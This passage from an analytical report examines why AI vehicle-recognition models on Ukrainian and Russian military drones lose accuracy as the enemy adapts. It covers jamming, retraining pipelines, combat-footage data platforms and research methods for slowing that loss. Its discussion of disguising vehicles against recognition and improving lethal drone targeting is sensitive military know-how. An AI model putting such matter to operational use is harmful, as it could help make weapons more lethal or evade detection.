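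Two months later The Washington Post reported on confidential Ukrainian assessments that describe a slower decline in accuracy. More than half of the shells hit their targets in early 2023, but less than 10% did several months later. These figures are better evidence because they come from direct visual observation, although the Ukrainian military was using the assessments to press for improved weapons. Patt's six-week figure might apply to a single sector after Russian jammers arrived there, but he doesn't say so.

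The low figure is also uncertain because, according to the assessments, crews fired far fewer shells later in the period and many landed unobserved. One observed hit in 16 shots, for example, would give a rate of 6%, but the true rate could be anywhere from below 1% to about 30%. The Washington Post also reported that guided shells from other Western countries had become less effective. Some of them don't use GPS, and the newspaper said it was unclear why those had declined too. Jamming may therefore not fully explain Excalibur's decline either.

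The Post's account of JDAM, a kit that turns ordinary bombs into guided ones, shows each side adapting to the other. Ukraine began using JDAMs in February 2023, and their hit rate dropped within weeks. The United States and the manufacturers delivered a version more resistant to jamming in May. Russia stepped up its countermeasures over the summer, and the hit rate reached its lowest point in July. The fix took about three months to arrive, and Russia weakened it in about two. Even so, the hit rate stayed above 60% for much of the year.

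Patt said that a radio in Ukraine lasts about three months before it needs reprogramming or replacing. So a rapid loss of effect isn't evidence of a weakness peculiar to AI. But AI models and GPS-guided weapons lose effect for different reasons. A jammer can affect every GPS-guided weapon that passes through its signal, whereas the enemy has to paint trucks one at a time to keep a model from recognising them. Better recognition of trucks wouldn't have helped Excalibur, because it had no camera.

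### Failures that leave no recording

Jamming also makes it harder to improve the software. When the video link fails, the pilot's recording no longer shows the view from the drone's camera. Telemetry, the stream of data on the drone's height, speed and condition, may stop too. The onboard computer might store its own copy, but the warhead usually destroys it, or the wreck lies behind Russian lines. Developers then don't know whether the software's lock slipped off the target, the target drove behind a tree or the drone's battery died.

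Suppose a unit makes 100 attacks with automatic guidance. In the 50 without jamming, 40 drones hit and 10 miss. In the 50 with jamming, 20 hit and 30 miss. Usable recordings survive from all the flights without jamming but from only one in ten of the flights with jamming. The developers would then have recordings of 42 hits and 13 misses. The success rate would appear to be 76%, although the true rate is 60%. They would also have recordings of only three of the 30 misses under jamming, the condition for which they built the guidance.

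As with Zvook's drone recordings, more footage of the same kind would probably not help much. If developers train or tune the software mainly on clean footage, it will improve most at the approaches a pilot could have flown by hand.

A second drone filming the attack from a distance can show whether the first one hit, but it doesn't record the images that the guidance software was working from. The War Zone's *Automated Terminal Attack Capability Appears To Be Making Its Way Into Ukraine’s* describes footage of what a Ukrainian activist presented as a nearly automatic strike on a tank. The drone that filmed it was too far away to show details of the attacking drone. Drones that drop a bomb and fly home would be more useful because they could bring back their recordings. The Fourth Law was testing automatic bombing in a laboratory when CSIS interviewed the company.

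Jamming sometimes cuts off the pilot's commands but not the video. A jammer near the target mainly affects the receiver on the drone, which picks up those commands. The video receiver is with the pilot, perhaps kilometres away, and may use a different frequency. The pilot cannot intervene if the target lock fails, but may still be able to watch and record a valuable example of the failure.

### A cable instead of a model

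Fibre-optic drones avoid the problem by replacing the radio link with a thin glass fibre, which unwinds as the drone flies and carries commands and video as light. Radio jamming doesn't affect this link, and hills don't block it the way they block radio signals, so the pilot keeps a clear picture and control until impact.

Russia began fielding these drones in 2024 and used them as it retook most of the land Ukraine had seized in Russia's Kursk region, according to Euromaidan Press. The Institute for the Study of War thinks Russia probably developed them so that it wouldn't have to wait for machine vision to mature. By mid-2025 Ukraine was racing to catch up. Vitaliy Goncharuk, a former chairman of Ukraine's AI committee, said that fibre optics had turned out "far more effective than AI-based targeting", which often failed in unusual situations. He cited no hit rates, but his background gives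 him no obvious reason to play down AI.

A human pilot who can see the target through a fibre-optic link doesn't need a recognition model that could go out of date. But the fibre adds weight and can snag or break, the drone can fly no further than its cable, and each drone needs a pilot's full attention. Fibre is therefore much less suitable for hunting trucks 100 km behind the front. Lyuba Shipovich, whose organisation Dignitas runs a Ukrainian drone project, said in 2025 that AI targeting worked best at 40 to 120 km, against fixed targets such as radars and jamming stations.

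Fibre-optic drones could also help developers improve automatic guidance, because they can record the whole approach through heavy jamming, including the last seconds that radio video often loses. Developers could run target lock software on those recordings and find the frame in which it would have lost the target. The recordings couldn't show where the drone would have flown after that, because a human was steering it.

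## Ukraine's retraining system, from roadside cameras to shared combat data

The clearest documented case of wartime events making recognition models less useful dates from the first weeks of the invasion, when Russian columns were moving all over Ukraine. To track them, a group of volunteers collected footage from fixed cameras along major roads, labelled the vehicles in it and trained models to recognise them. CSIS reports that the models' detections, combined with the location data attached to each video, helped the army work out what equipment Russia was moving and where. After Russian forces retreated from northern Ukraine, their vehicles no longer moved freely on the roads in most areas. The cameras then filmed few Russian vehicles, and the models became much less useful.

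The retreat ended in early April 2022, about six weeks after the invasion began, so the models can't have been fully useful for long. CSIS gives no accuracy figures from before or after the retreat. The models may have remained just as accurate at the roadside, but there was now little there to detect. Russia didn't retreat to escape the cameras, so the retreat isn't an example of an enemy adapting to software.

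The volunteers became the Avengers team, part of the defence ministry's Delta project, which runs the army's shared digital map. They turned to drone footage, for which their old models were badly suited. A roadside camera films from a fixed height and vehicles pass it at about the same distance, whereas a drone's height and distance from vehicles vary. In an image 1,920 pixels wide with a 60-degree field of view, a seven-metre truck would be about 580 pixels long at 20 metres and 12 at a kilometre. From above, the camera also films mostly the truck's roof instead of its wheels and cab. Meanwhile, the amount of footage grew enormously, and the team had to rethink how it collected, labelled and tested data.

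### Common labels and a harder test

According to CSIS, no commercial product in 2022 could analyse drone footage and classify Russian equipment, so the team had to build its own models, which required labelled images. The ministry didn't have enough people to label them, so volunteers and private companies helped. Annotators from different groups can easily label the same thing differently. If one labels a burnt-out tank as a tank and another leaves it out, the model trains on contradictory examples. The team therefore wrote common rules on matters such as image resolution, season and metadata (the record of when, where and how a picture was taken).

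The team calls the labelled pictures a "universal military data set". The labels follow one standard, so developers can filter the pictures, for example to get only winter footage from a certain type of camera.

The team also built a separate validation set, which includes pictures of a given Russian tank in different colours, under camouflage, hidden in bushes and covered with an anti-drone net. These pictures are a much harder test than ordinary ones, and should expose a model that relies on green paint to recognise tanks. CSIS says the set helps the team assess false positives accurately, but pictures of hidden tanks mainly reveal missed targets. To count false positives, testers also need many pictures without tanks.

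The validation set can't include a disguise that nobody has seen yet. When the first striped trucks appeared, the set presumably contained no stripes, so a model could have passed the test and still missed them. Neighbouring frames of a video are also almost identical, so if one goes into training and the next into validation, the score partly measures how well the model remembers its training images. CSIS reports that the training and validation sets don't overlap, but not whether the team separates them by frame, by flight or by place.

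The team found that small models, each specialised in one kind of footage, were much more accurate than a single model for everything. One might handle video from a particular drone and another satellite images. CSIS gives no scores for this comparison. Each small model takes fewer resources to retrain, but there are more of them. If 12 models look for trucks and Russia repaints its trucks, the team can label the new pictures once but has to train, test and release 12 updates.

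### Vezha and the 70% figure

Vezha is Delta's live video service. Several operators can watch the same stream and log what they see, such as a tank's position or an artillery strike, and their entries appear on the map with screenshots. When CSIS did its interviews, people still did most of this work. The recognition models helped rank the streams, placing those with fighting or a lot of traffic above those over empty fields. After a flight, the team used the models to analyze only the most difficult footage, such as video from high altitude, because computing time was expensive. People could handle the clearer video from low-flying Mavic drones.

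Ranking streams this way could make missed targets even harder to discover. If the models don't recognise striped trucks, the software may detect nothing on a road with ten of them. The video of that road would then move down the list, and fewer people would watch it. CSIS doesn't report any such case, but the risk follows from the design.

The system has grown a lot. In September 2024, Ukraine's Ministry of Defence said the system was detecting 12,000 targets a week, according to Vialko's *Ukrainian Armed Forces identify 12,000 targets weekly using AI*. In August 2026, the ministry said in *Ukrainian defense companies to train their own AI models* that the system was handling more than 100,000 drone video streams a month, or about 3,300 a day. The first figure counts detections and the second counts videos, so they don't show how fast the system grew. The detection count may also include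 the same tank several times if several drones filmed it.

The ministry also said that the software detects 70% of all enemy targets in real time. This is the only recent public figure for the recall of a Ukrainian system that searches drone video, but the ministry owns the system, published the figure in an announcement meant to attract companies, and didn't explain how it measured recall. Rozouvan (2026), in *UK considering using Ukraine's Avengers Labs data for target identification*, repeated the figure without testing it.

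The ministry's claim about "all" targets depends on how they were counted, and the most convenient count is the list that Vezha's operators logged. Suppose drones film 100 Russian vehicles, and the operators log 80. If the software finds 56 of those 80, its score is 70%. If it finds only four of the 20 that the operators missed, it has found 60 of the 100 vehicles, so its true recall is 60%. The ministry's figure also combines tanks, artillery, infantry and Shaheds, and a model could do very well on one of them and badly on another. The ministry gave no precision figure with it, so we can't tell how many false alarms the operators have to reject.

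### One retraining cycle, step by step

No developer appears to have published a full timetable for retraining a Ukrainian model after Russian forces adapt, but the individual steps are fairly clear. A new paint pattern on trucks illustrates what each step involves.

Someone first has to notice that the model is failing. An operator might see a striped truck on the screen with no box around it and report it. Developers could use Vezha to check more systematically, by comparing what operators logged by hand with what the software detected in the same video. A growing number of trucks found only by people would be an early warning. This works only while people still watch a fair share of the footage.

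Next, developers have to collect the footage. Streams that pass through Delta are already in one place. The Express Tribune (2024) reported that OCHI, a non-profit Ukrainian system, had also gathered two million hours of video from more than 15,000 drone crews by the end of 2024. But a lot of footage remains with individual units, and a one-way drone that loses its video link may leave no recording. Developers and drone makers interviewed for Euromaidan Press' *9,000 drones, terabytes a day* described data scattered across separate databases, which takes work to assemble.

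The next step is selecting footage, which is a big job because so much of it is irrelevant. *Ukraine is now the world's AI war lab* (Ritters, DW, 2026) reports that the archive open to Ukraine's partners grows by more than five terabytes a day. If the video takes up two megabits per second, that is about 5,600 hours of footage, which would take nearly 700 people eight hours each to watch once. Software can search for likely pictures, but a model that doesn't recognise stripes won't find many striped trucks, so someone may have to find a few examples by hand and then search for similar pictures.

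Annotators then draw and check the boxes. At one minute per frame, the ministry's five million labelled frames would have taken about 83,000 hours, or five months for 100 people working full time. The real total may be much lower, because the Avengers team developed models that propose boxes for its analysts to correct. These models save the most time on vehicles they already detect well, so analysts still have to do more by hand when a vehicle has a new disguise.

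Small models speed up training more than any other step. Developers normally retrain the existing model instead of starting from scratch, and mix older pictures with the new ones so that the model doesn't get worse at recognising green trucks.

Developers have to check that the new model finds striped trucks, still finds green ones and doesn't flag more civilian vehicles than the old one. If they have pictures of only 50 striped trucks to test on, and the model finds 40, its recall on striped trucks could plausibly be anywhere from 67% to 89%. Waiting for more pictures would narrow that range but give Russia more time to change the pattern.

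Finally, the update has to reach the equipment. When software analyses video on a server, as in Vezha, one installation can improve the analysis of every stream. Onboard models are harder to update because each drone carries its own copy. If a unit had 300 one-way drones in storage and used 15 a day, it would still be flying the old model almost three weeks after an update's release unless someone updated the stored drones. *Over 100 Ukrainian companies are already leveraging Brave1 Dataroom* states the ministry's goal of putting computer vision and AI on every drone at the front. If the ministry reaches that goal, many more drones will need updates.

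Published times and costs cover only parts of this cycle, and they come from different systems.

| Step | Published time or cost | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing a failure | None found in public accounts | |
| Recovering footage | About a week, according to CSIS | Recordings of a new drone's sound for Zvook |
| Selecting and labelling | The slowest and most expensive part, along with training, according to a developer in Euromaidan Press | Building high-quality models in general |
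| Training | Overnight | Maven's emergency retraining in 2022, apparently with labelling included |
| Testing | None found in public accounts | |
| Sending the update | No time given, but done remotely | Zvook's listening stations |

The developer in the third row, who goes by "Walrus", has direct experience from working on AI drones for Ukraine's National Guard, and nothing in his account suggests that he is selling a labelling service. But he was describing how to develop a good model, which differs somewhat from responding to a new disguise, where the days before labelling starts may matter more. If nobody notices the stripes for ten days and developers need another week to collect enough pictures of them, halving three days of labelling would shorten a cycle of nearly three weeks by a day and a half. Labelling is probably the slowest step in building a large dataset, but when only a few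 vehicles have new paint, noticing the change and waiting for examples could easily take longer.

The best public indication of labelling costs comes from the United States. DefenseScoop's *Data from ‘half a million hours of Ukraine conflict drone footage’* (2026) reports that the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which handles American satellite imagery, gave Enabled Intelligence a data-labelling contract in 2025 worth up to $708 million over seven years, or about $100 million a year. The work supports computer vision for intelligence in general, including parts of Maven. Ukraine's costs are probably far lower, since wages are lower and volunteers did some of the labelling, but the contract shows how much human work an army may need to pay for.

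### Plenty of video, little of it ready to use

Euromaidan Press reports that more than 9,000 Ukrainian drones are in the air, collecting many terabytes of footage a day. But the dozen-plus developers, drone makers and military insiders it interviewed agreed that the footage varies greatly in quality. Walrus said the challenge was having enough "properly labeled and cleaned" data, and that good labels mattered far more than a good model.

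Merlin Hipp, founder of the German company Lancelot Systems, put more weight on quantity. His company's AI has trained on "millions" of videos, and he credited its effectiveness to the amount of data and to consistent, high-quality training. He was describing his own product and gave no test results. The two positions may differ less than they seem to, because millions of videos will include more seasons, places and disguises than a few thousand, and the extra clips in Zvook's experiment probably lacked that variety.

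Poor footage can be useful for training, because a model trained only on clean pictures won't be ready for a drone camera that produces blurred, flickering video. Developers need blurred pictures in which the annotators still know what the object is, perhaps because another drone filmed the same truck more clearly, so that the model doesn't learn from guesses.

The usefulness of the data also depends on the task. Another National Guard developer, who goes by "Jack", pointed out that detecting a distant Shahed is a different problem from tracking a quadcopter at 200 metres, and that thermal tracking at night differs from tracking in daylight. Each needs its own training and evaluation. Brian Streem, whose company Vermeer makes drones that navigate by matching images of the terrain, thought that a team of AI engineers given all this "magical data" would first ask what they were supposed to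 do with it. The size of an archive therefore gives little idea of how quickly developers can fix a particular failure. A developer who needs thermal pictures of striped trucks in summer may find only a few hundred among millions of frames.

### Two Ukrainian platforms

In 2026 the defence ministry opened its labelled data to outside companies through two platforms. One of them, Brave1 Dataroom, focuses on aerial targets. It uses Palantir's software and started with visual and thermal images that service members had gathered of targets such as Shaheds. The ministry invited Ukrainian developers to train and test models there after a security check (*Ministry of Defence launches Brave1 Dataroom*). More than 100 have since gained access.

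The ministry also reports that a Brave1 participant has developed technology that can automate 95% of the interception process. This is the share of the work the software does, not its accuracy or the share of drones it intercepts.

Avengers AI Labs, also called Avengers Labs, offers a wider range of targets and draws mostly on Delta. In March, Mykhailo Fedorov, then defence minister, announced that allies could train their drone software on Ukrainian battlefield data (Reuters, *Ukraine opens battlefield data access to allies' AI models*, 2026). In August the ministry gave Ukrainian defence companies access, and the first of them signed licences. Applicants must not have owners or managers with ties to Russia, have businesses there, be under sanctions or operate in occupied territory.

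If the Avengers team labels the first 2,000 pictures of a new disguise, every company that shares the dataset can use them, and small firms don't have to find their own. But companies that rely on the same data may also make the same mistakes. If the dataset contains few pictures of a certain truck under netting, many different drones could miss that truck. A company that also collects its own footage would be less likely to have this problem.

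Britain became the first foreign partner when President Zelensky and Prime Minister Andy Burnham signed an agreement in Kyiv on 24 August. A month later the British defence ministry invited up to 12 companies to propose uses for the platform. That figure is the maximum number of places, not a count of firms already training models, although headlines such as that of *Ukraine is opening access to 5 million frames of real combat* (Mukhina, 2026) refer to 12 British weapons makers. Ukraine's conditions also allow Britain less than the access to the full archive that DroneXL (2026) describes.

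One of the first two British projects turns buried fibre-optic cables into sensors that can protect military bases, and the other explores low-power AI chips for drones and robots, according to the UK government's *New partnership set to see the UK and Ukraine develop battle winning technology*. Neither has much to do with finding trucks, but a defence source told Rozouvan that Britain was also considering using the data for "decision support and target identification functions". Even if British firms build better recognition models, Ukraine may not respond faster to a new disguise, because the pictures still have to go through the same collection and labelling before any of the firms can train on them.

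### Training on pictures that nobody can copy

Combat footage can reveal where a unit operates, how it fights and what it targets, so Walrus called security the main concern in sharing it. Ukraine therefore brings developers' software to the data. Livingstone (2026), in *Ukraine’s deadly AI training platform for drone tech opens to UK companies*, reports that the defence ministry anonymises the data and releases it after a delay. British companies work inside a secure system and can't download the dataset.

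A drone manufacturer can request footage that matches its own product, such as in altitude, camera type or resolution, and then train its model in the platform's protected environment. The public descriptions give little technical detail, but in systems of this kind a company usually uploads its training program, often with an existing model. The platform's computers then train the model on the selected footage. The company receives the scores and eventually the finished model, but the footage stays on the platform.

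A trained model is much smaller than the data used to train it. A small detector with three million adjustable numbers, at four bytes each, would take up 12 megabytes, while five million pictures of 200 kilobytes each would take up a terabyte, more than 80,000 times as much. The model therefore can't contain the whole archive. But anyone who obtains a working copy can still learn something by feeding it pictures of differently painted trucks and seeing which ones it misses, so the drone's software needs protection even if the pictures are secure.

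This arrangement may make it harder for developers to find out why a model fails. With their own data, they could look at the trucks the model missed and might notice that most were half under a tree, or that an annotator had labelled them wrongly. If the platform shows them only a score, they can tell that recall fell but not why. It isn't clear how much of this checking Ukraine allows. Fedorov said that partners could work with a large collection of labelled photos and video without direct access to sensitive information, which suggests that they can look at some pictures but not all.

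Journalists have described the access in conflicting ways. Ritters wrote of "direct access" to more than two million hours of footage through a portal that opened in March, while the ministry emphasises the controls and counts its labelled data in frames. OCHI had reported the same total by December 2024. An archive that grows by terabytes a day should be much larger 18 months later, so either the two archives are separate or Ritters repeated an old figure.

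Livingstone's report doesn't give the length of the security delay. If the ministry held new pictures back for a month, an outside company couldn't begin training on a new paint pattern until Russia had used it for at least that long. The delay would hardly matter for general skills, such as recognising a howitzer in snow. It may be sensible for foreign firms to work on problems that change slowly while Ukrainian teams with fresh footage handle urgent changes, but none of the announcements describes such a plan.

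### Russia's platform

Russia now has a similar service. On 12 October 2026 its defence ministry said that drone developers could use recorded combat footage to train military neural networks, and that more than 40 organisations had joined. The footage comes from FPV drones, other multirotor drones and fixed-wing aircraft, according to *Russia Turns Battlefield Footage Into Fuel for Training Military AI* (2026) by Sputnik, a Russian state outlet that relied on the ministry's statement. The Ukrainian outlet Militarnyi also covered the service, in *Russia Gives Drone Developers Access to a Large Video Dataset*, but its article doesn't independently confirm that the platform works.

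The ministry described the video as "processed", which could mean that annotators have labelled every vehicle or only that someone has cut the recordings into clips and removed sensitive details. Developers who receive unlabelled clips still have to label them, which is the most laborious step. The reported statement includes no frame count or accuracy figure. The 40 organisations can't be compared directly with the 100 companies in Brave1 Dataroom, because membership doesn't show how many models each group has trained or put into use.

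Seven months earlier, experts on the Russian military thought Russia was well behind in organising its data. Kateryna Stepanenko of the Institute for the Study of War told Euromaidan Press that Russia was trying to develop a system like Delta but didn't have one yet. It had relied heavily on Western servers, so saving every drone's footage became hard once it needed other storage. Samuel Bendett, an adviser at the American research organisation CNA, described Russia's systems for giving troops data as a "patchwork", mostly confined to higher commands.

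The October announcement suggests that Russia has begun to address the problem, but it doesn't show how far Russia has got. A training archive is easier to build than a system like Delta, because developers can work with recordings that arrive on a hard drive a week late, while a live map needs a constant stream of data from the front. Russia could therefore retrain its models reasonably quickly even if it still lags in sharing live video. Its own drones film Ukrainian vehicles every day, so it doesn't need Ukraine's archive to learn what they look like.

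### The private trade in combat footage

Some of the footage is now a commercial product. In June 2026 DefenseScoop reported that Enabled Intelligence, the Virginia company with the large American labelling contract, had added drone video from Ukraine to its data library. Its chief executive, Peter Kant, said the collection contained more than half a million hours. He said the company had already labelled and checked it for detecting objects in the air, classifying vehicles and recognising activity on the ground. Approved users in the United States, Ukraine and NATO countries can access it, and Kant also expected civilian uses such as deliveries.

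It is unclear what "labelled" means for a dataset this large. At one labelled frame per second, half a million hours would come to 1.8 billion frames, 360 times as many as the Avengers dataset. People probably couldn't have drawn boxes on that many by hand. The company may have given some clips a single label, or used software to carry a box from one frame to the next. Both methods are common and useful, but a buyer would want to know which one the company used, because when a truck passes behind a tree, tracking software may label the tree as a truck.

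Kant said the footage included every weather condition and type of terrain, but this is a sales claim with no published breakdown. He didn't disclose where the video came from, and a buyer who doesn't know its origin can't easily rule out tampering. For a model that has to work at the front this year, the date of the footage may matter more than the number of hours. Half a million hours from 2023 would contain a wide variety of Russian vehicles but none of the striped trucks.

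Some observers worry about the trade for other reasons. The recordings show attacks on soldiers and vehicles, and people trying to dodge drones, according to UNITED24 Media. A September 2026 article by Cory Alpert, published in Japanese by MIT Technology Review as *戦場映像がAI訓練に、ウクライナ戦争が生んだ「新たな金脈」*, describes a new market without a regulator. Alpert argues that the recordings will stay valuable long after the fighting because war produces unusual situations that AI companies find hard to recreate. Each flight can also yield the operator's control inputs, which let a buyer study how the operator reacted. For Ukraine, the data is a quick way to attract money and partners.

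Alpert doesn't think a country fighting for its survival should have to regulate this industry alone, and wants the other states and companies involved to help close the legal gap. The case for outside help is stronger for private sales than for Ukraine's own platforms. The ministry vets its users and can cut off a company that breaks the rules, because the pictures never leave its system. If a seller hands over the files, the buyer can copy them, and the seller has no practical way to get them back. DefenseScoop didn't report how Enabled Intelligence delivers its half a million hours of video, so it isn't clear whether buyers receive the files.

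## Training methods meant to slow the loss of accuracy

Even with a large archive of combat footage, a recognition model will be out of date for a while after each new disguise appears. Developers can try to shorten that period, or build models that lose less accuracy during it. The evidence for these methods comes mostly from laboratory tests on public or simulated pictures, so the scores don't show how well the methods work at the front. Unless otherwise noted, the scores are the researchers' own measurements.

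### Software that warns of a shift

A shift detector checks whether new pictures differ from the training pictures, typically by comparing the numbers that the recognition model computes from each picture shortly before it assigns a label. Nobody has to label the new pictures by hand, so the detector could raise an alarm before anyone has counted the trucks the model misses.

In November 2026 Almansour and Tonguz tested how well three open-source packages detect the shift when models are given aerial pictures from collections they hadn't trained on. Two of the packages, Alibi-Detect and NannyML, apply statistical tests to batches of 16, 32 or 64 pictures. Larger batches generally made the shift easier to detect, but the tests differed widely. Alibi-Detect's Cramér–von Mises test detected it consistently with only 16 pictures, while NannyML's Hellinger test often missed it until the batches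 grew. Results also varied with the network and the new pictures, so a test that works well in one place may not work well in another.

The third package, PyTorch-OOD, classifies each picture separately as familiar or unfamiliar. It took 0.15 to 3.7 milliseconds per picture, but its results were poor. Given one familiar and one unfamiliar picture, its best method scored the unfamiliar one as more unusual 77% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. At settings that classified 95% of one group correctly, the methods misclassified 83 to 88% of the other.

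The study's batch timings don't include the time needed to collect the pictures. A camera at 30 frames a second films 64 frames in about two seconds, but they would all show nearly the same scene. At one picture every ten seconds, collecting a batch of 64 would take almost 11 minutes. That is too slow to help a drone already on its way to a target, but negligible compared with the days or weeks that retraining may take.

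Paint is harder for these detectors to catch than snow. The pictures in the study differed across the whole scene, but a distant truck might cover 17 by 6 pixels of a 640-by-480 frame, or 0.03% of it, so new paint would hardly change the numbers for the whole picture. Developers could run the detector on cut-outs of vehicles instead, but the recognition model only supplies cut-outs of the vehicles it finds, so the detector would still give no alarm for the trucks the model misses.

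### Pictures of a disguise nobody has filmed

When developers have few photographs of a new disguise, they can create synthetic ones. One method is to repaint a 3D model of a truck and render it from many angles. Because the software sets the truck's position in each image, it can draw the box around the truck automatically. Another method is to train an image generator on a few real photographs and have it produce more.

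Fokkinga, van Woerden and colleagues (2026), in *Class-specific diffusion models improve military object detection in a low-data domain*, tested both methods at TNO on 15 types of military vehicle. They scored the detectors by mean average precision, out of 100, on 449 real photographs.

| Training pictures | 8 real photographs per type | 24 real photographs per type |
|---|---|---|
| Real photographs only | 62.9 | 83.1 |
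| Real photographs and generated images | 70.9 | 85.9 |
| Real photographs and 3D simulations | 77.8 | 87.9 |
| All three, with 3D outlines guiding the generator | 82.7 | 89.3 |

A detector trained only on 2,250 simulated pictures scored 26.6, far lower than one trained on 120 real photographs. Simulated pictures helped most when real ones were scarce, as they would be in the first days after a new paint pattern appears. Even then, a detector trained on the best mixture of simulated pictures and eight real photographs per type scored slightly lower than one trained on 24 real photographs alone.

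The score of 26.6 is the most relevant one for a vehicle nobody has photographed. A familiar truck in new paint should be easier, because developers already have photographs of it in green. But most of the test pictures were close-ups in which the vehicle was easy to find, so the scores are weak evidence of how well the models would do on small vehicles seen from a drone.

Developers also have to guess what the enemy will do. If they simulate stripes and the Russians use netting, the pictures may not help much. They could instead give the simulated trucks hundreds of random patterns, making surface colour a poor clue to the label. *Domain generalization and synthetic data in object detection* (Hofmeijer, Fokkinga and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which training on deliberately distorted pictures made a network rely more on shape and less on texture. This should make paint less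 effective, but the network would also lose a clue that helps separate army trucks from civilian ones.

According to Defence Blog's *Sweden and France make AI that learns itself in combat*, the French company AI Verse says that organisations operating in Ukraine, including Soloma Avionics and STARK Defence, use or are testing its synthetic images. The company says it simulates the heat, blur and lens distortion that a particular sensor would record. Nobody has independently verified how much these images improve a model.

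### Sharing updates instead of footage

In federated training, each unit trains a copy of a shared model on its own labelled pictures and sends only the copy's new settings to a server. The server averages these settings, giving more weight to units with more pictures, and sends the result back to the units. After several rounds, the shared model has learned from every unit's pictures without any unit having to share them.

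In *Federated Learning for Object Detection*, Jimenez-Gutierrez, Zuazua and colleagues (2026) tested federated training on their own company's platform, Sherpa.ai. They divided a public set of military drone pictures among four computers standing in for drones. Their best model averaged 46.7 out of 100 when each computer trained alone, 71.4 with federated training and 73.2 when one computer had all the pictures. Comparing the last two scores is fairer, because a computer training alone had only a share of the pictures.

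The average loss was small, but some types of equipment had larger losses. The score for multiple rocket launchers was 84.0 with all the pictures in one place and 76.8 with federated training, and the score for radars fell from 68.1 to 60.3, while the score for tanks did not fall. Such losses could be a problem for recognizing new disguises, which only a few units may have filmed. If one of 20 equally large units has all the pictures of striped trucks, its copy of the model makes up only a twentieth of each average.

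Slow connections were less of a problem. When the researchers limited each computer's connection to 600 kilobits a second, training a similar small model took 3 hours 20 minutes instead of 2 hours, with little effect on accuracy. Each computer sent about 16 megabytes and received about 16 megabytes per round, for a total of 320 megabytes over ten rounds. The whole dataset has only 1,700 pictures. If each picture were 200 kilobytes, a quarter of them would total 85 megabytes, so sending the pictures would have used less bandwidth. Federated training saves bandwidth only when units have much more imagery than this.

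Secrecy is the better reason to use federated training, though the researchers warn that model updates can still leak information about the pictures. Each unit would also still have to label its own pictures. Scaleout, a Swedish company, plans to combine its federated training with AI Verse's synthetic pictures, so that models can start with simulations and improve in the field. Defence Blog's account of the partnership relies on a company statement, which doesn't show that units at the front can keep up with the labelling.

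### Learning from unlabelled footage

Some methods train a model on new pictures that it labels itself. Developers start with two copies of the model, a "teacher" and a "student". The teacher draws boxes on the new pictures, and the software keeps the boxes with high enough confidence scores. The student trains on these boxes as if a person had drawn them, and the software gradually updates the teacher with the student's changes.

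Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching in adverse scenes*, used this approach to adapt a vehicle detector from clear drone pictures to artificially foggy ones. Without any labels on the foggy pictures, its score rose from 34.6 to 66.9 overall and from 13.6 to 44.9 on trucks. But on 600 photographs of real haze, fog and snow, the adapted model scored only 37.7, and four competing methods did no better. The researchers hadn't adapted the models to those photographs, so this shows only that adapting to artificial fog carried over poorly to real weather. In a snowy scene, every method compared missed the buses, which the researchers attributed to the snow on them.

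A new disguise would probably cause the same problem. If the teacher doesn't recognise a striped truck, it draws no box, and the student learns to treat the truck as background. If the teacher labels it a bus with high confidence, the student copies the mistake. The method should work best when the model still recognises the object some of the time, as in thin fog. If the model never recognises the disguised object, people would have to label at least a few examples first.

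### Adding a thermal camera

A truck painted to evade detection in daylight images may still show up in thermal ones. Developers can feed both kinds of image into one network, or run a separate model on each and merge the detections. Suppose a daylight model finds 40% of striped trucks and a thermal model finds 70%. If their misses are unrelated, together they find 82%. But if the daylight model also misses every truck the thermal model misses, perhaps because those trucks are under thick netting, together they find only 70%. Merging the detections also combines the two models' false alarms.

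Experiments that only simulate a thermal camera can't measure this benefit. In *Comparative Analysis of Military Detection Using Drone Imagery Across Multiple Visual Spectrums*, Shuvo, Panth and colleagues (2026) trained a small detector separately on four altered versions of the same military drone pictures. It scored 60.3 out of 100 on grey pictures, 68.0 on "thermal" ones, 70.1 on imitation night vision and 69.4 on slightly hazy, blurred pictures. The researchers made the "thermal" pictures by recolouring grey versions of the photographs, so these contained no information about heat. Their gain of almost eight points over the grey pictures must have another cause, perhaps stronger contrast or chance differences in training. The study left combining the four types to future work.

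A second sensor also means more retraining, because developers need labelled thermal images as well as ordinary ones, and a new covering may change how a target looks in both. Hofmeijer and colleagues add that models that link images with text learned mostly from colour photographs, so they may work poorly on thermal images.

### Why new pictures can erase old knowledge

A network uses the same adjustable numbers to recognise green trucks and striped trucks. If developers retrain it only on striped trucks, the corrections that improve its performance on those can make it worse at recognising green ones. Specialists call this "catastrophic forgetting".

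In the 2026 tests on French and Norwegian military footage, extra training on drone pictures made one detector better on aerial images but worse on ground-level ones, which looks like an example of this effect.

The usual remedy is to mix old pictures with the new ones, a method called "replay". When learning to recognise striped trucks makes the model worse at recognising green ones, its errors on the green trucks in the mix help correct this. If developers add 200 pictures of striped trucks to 20,000 old pictures, the new ones make up only about 1% of the training set, so the model may learn them slowly. Developers can show the new pictures more often, as Fokkinga and colleagues did with their scarce photographs. To balance 120 photographs against 2,250 simulations, each photograph has to appear about 19 times as often as each simulation. But with so much repetition, the model may memorise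 those particular pictures instead of learning what striped trucks have in common.

Old pictures can also make a model less accurate if their correct labels have since changed, for example because an army has started to carry ammunition in civilian vans. Developers have to relabel or remove those pictures.

### Small models on drones, large models on servers

A large general vision model may recognise a repainted truck without retraining because it has learned from a far greater variety of pictures. The Russian blogger's test, in which three AI chatbots identified a striped truck, is a small piece of evidence for this. But Hofmeijer and colleagues note that even large general models lose accuracy on unfamiliar data, especially in specialised fields such as the military.

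The main obstacle to putting large models on drones is computing power. The best small model that Jimenez-Gutierrez and colleagues tested, YOLO26 nano, needs about 6 billion arithmetic operations per image. The detector that Chen and colleagues adapted to fog needs about 103 billion, even though it is a modest-sized model with 40 million parameters. A general vision model with 12 billion parameters, at two bytes each, would need 24 gigabytes of memory just to store them.

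YOLO26 nano processed about 99 pictures a second on a workstation graphics card, which doesn't show how fast it would run on a cheap drone. On a hypothetical drone chip that completes 500 billion useful operations a second, the nano model could process about 80 pictures a second and the fog detector about five. At the slower rate, a drone flying at 110 km/h would cover six metres between pictures. Five pictures a second might be enough to search a road, but would leave little time for corrections just before impact.

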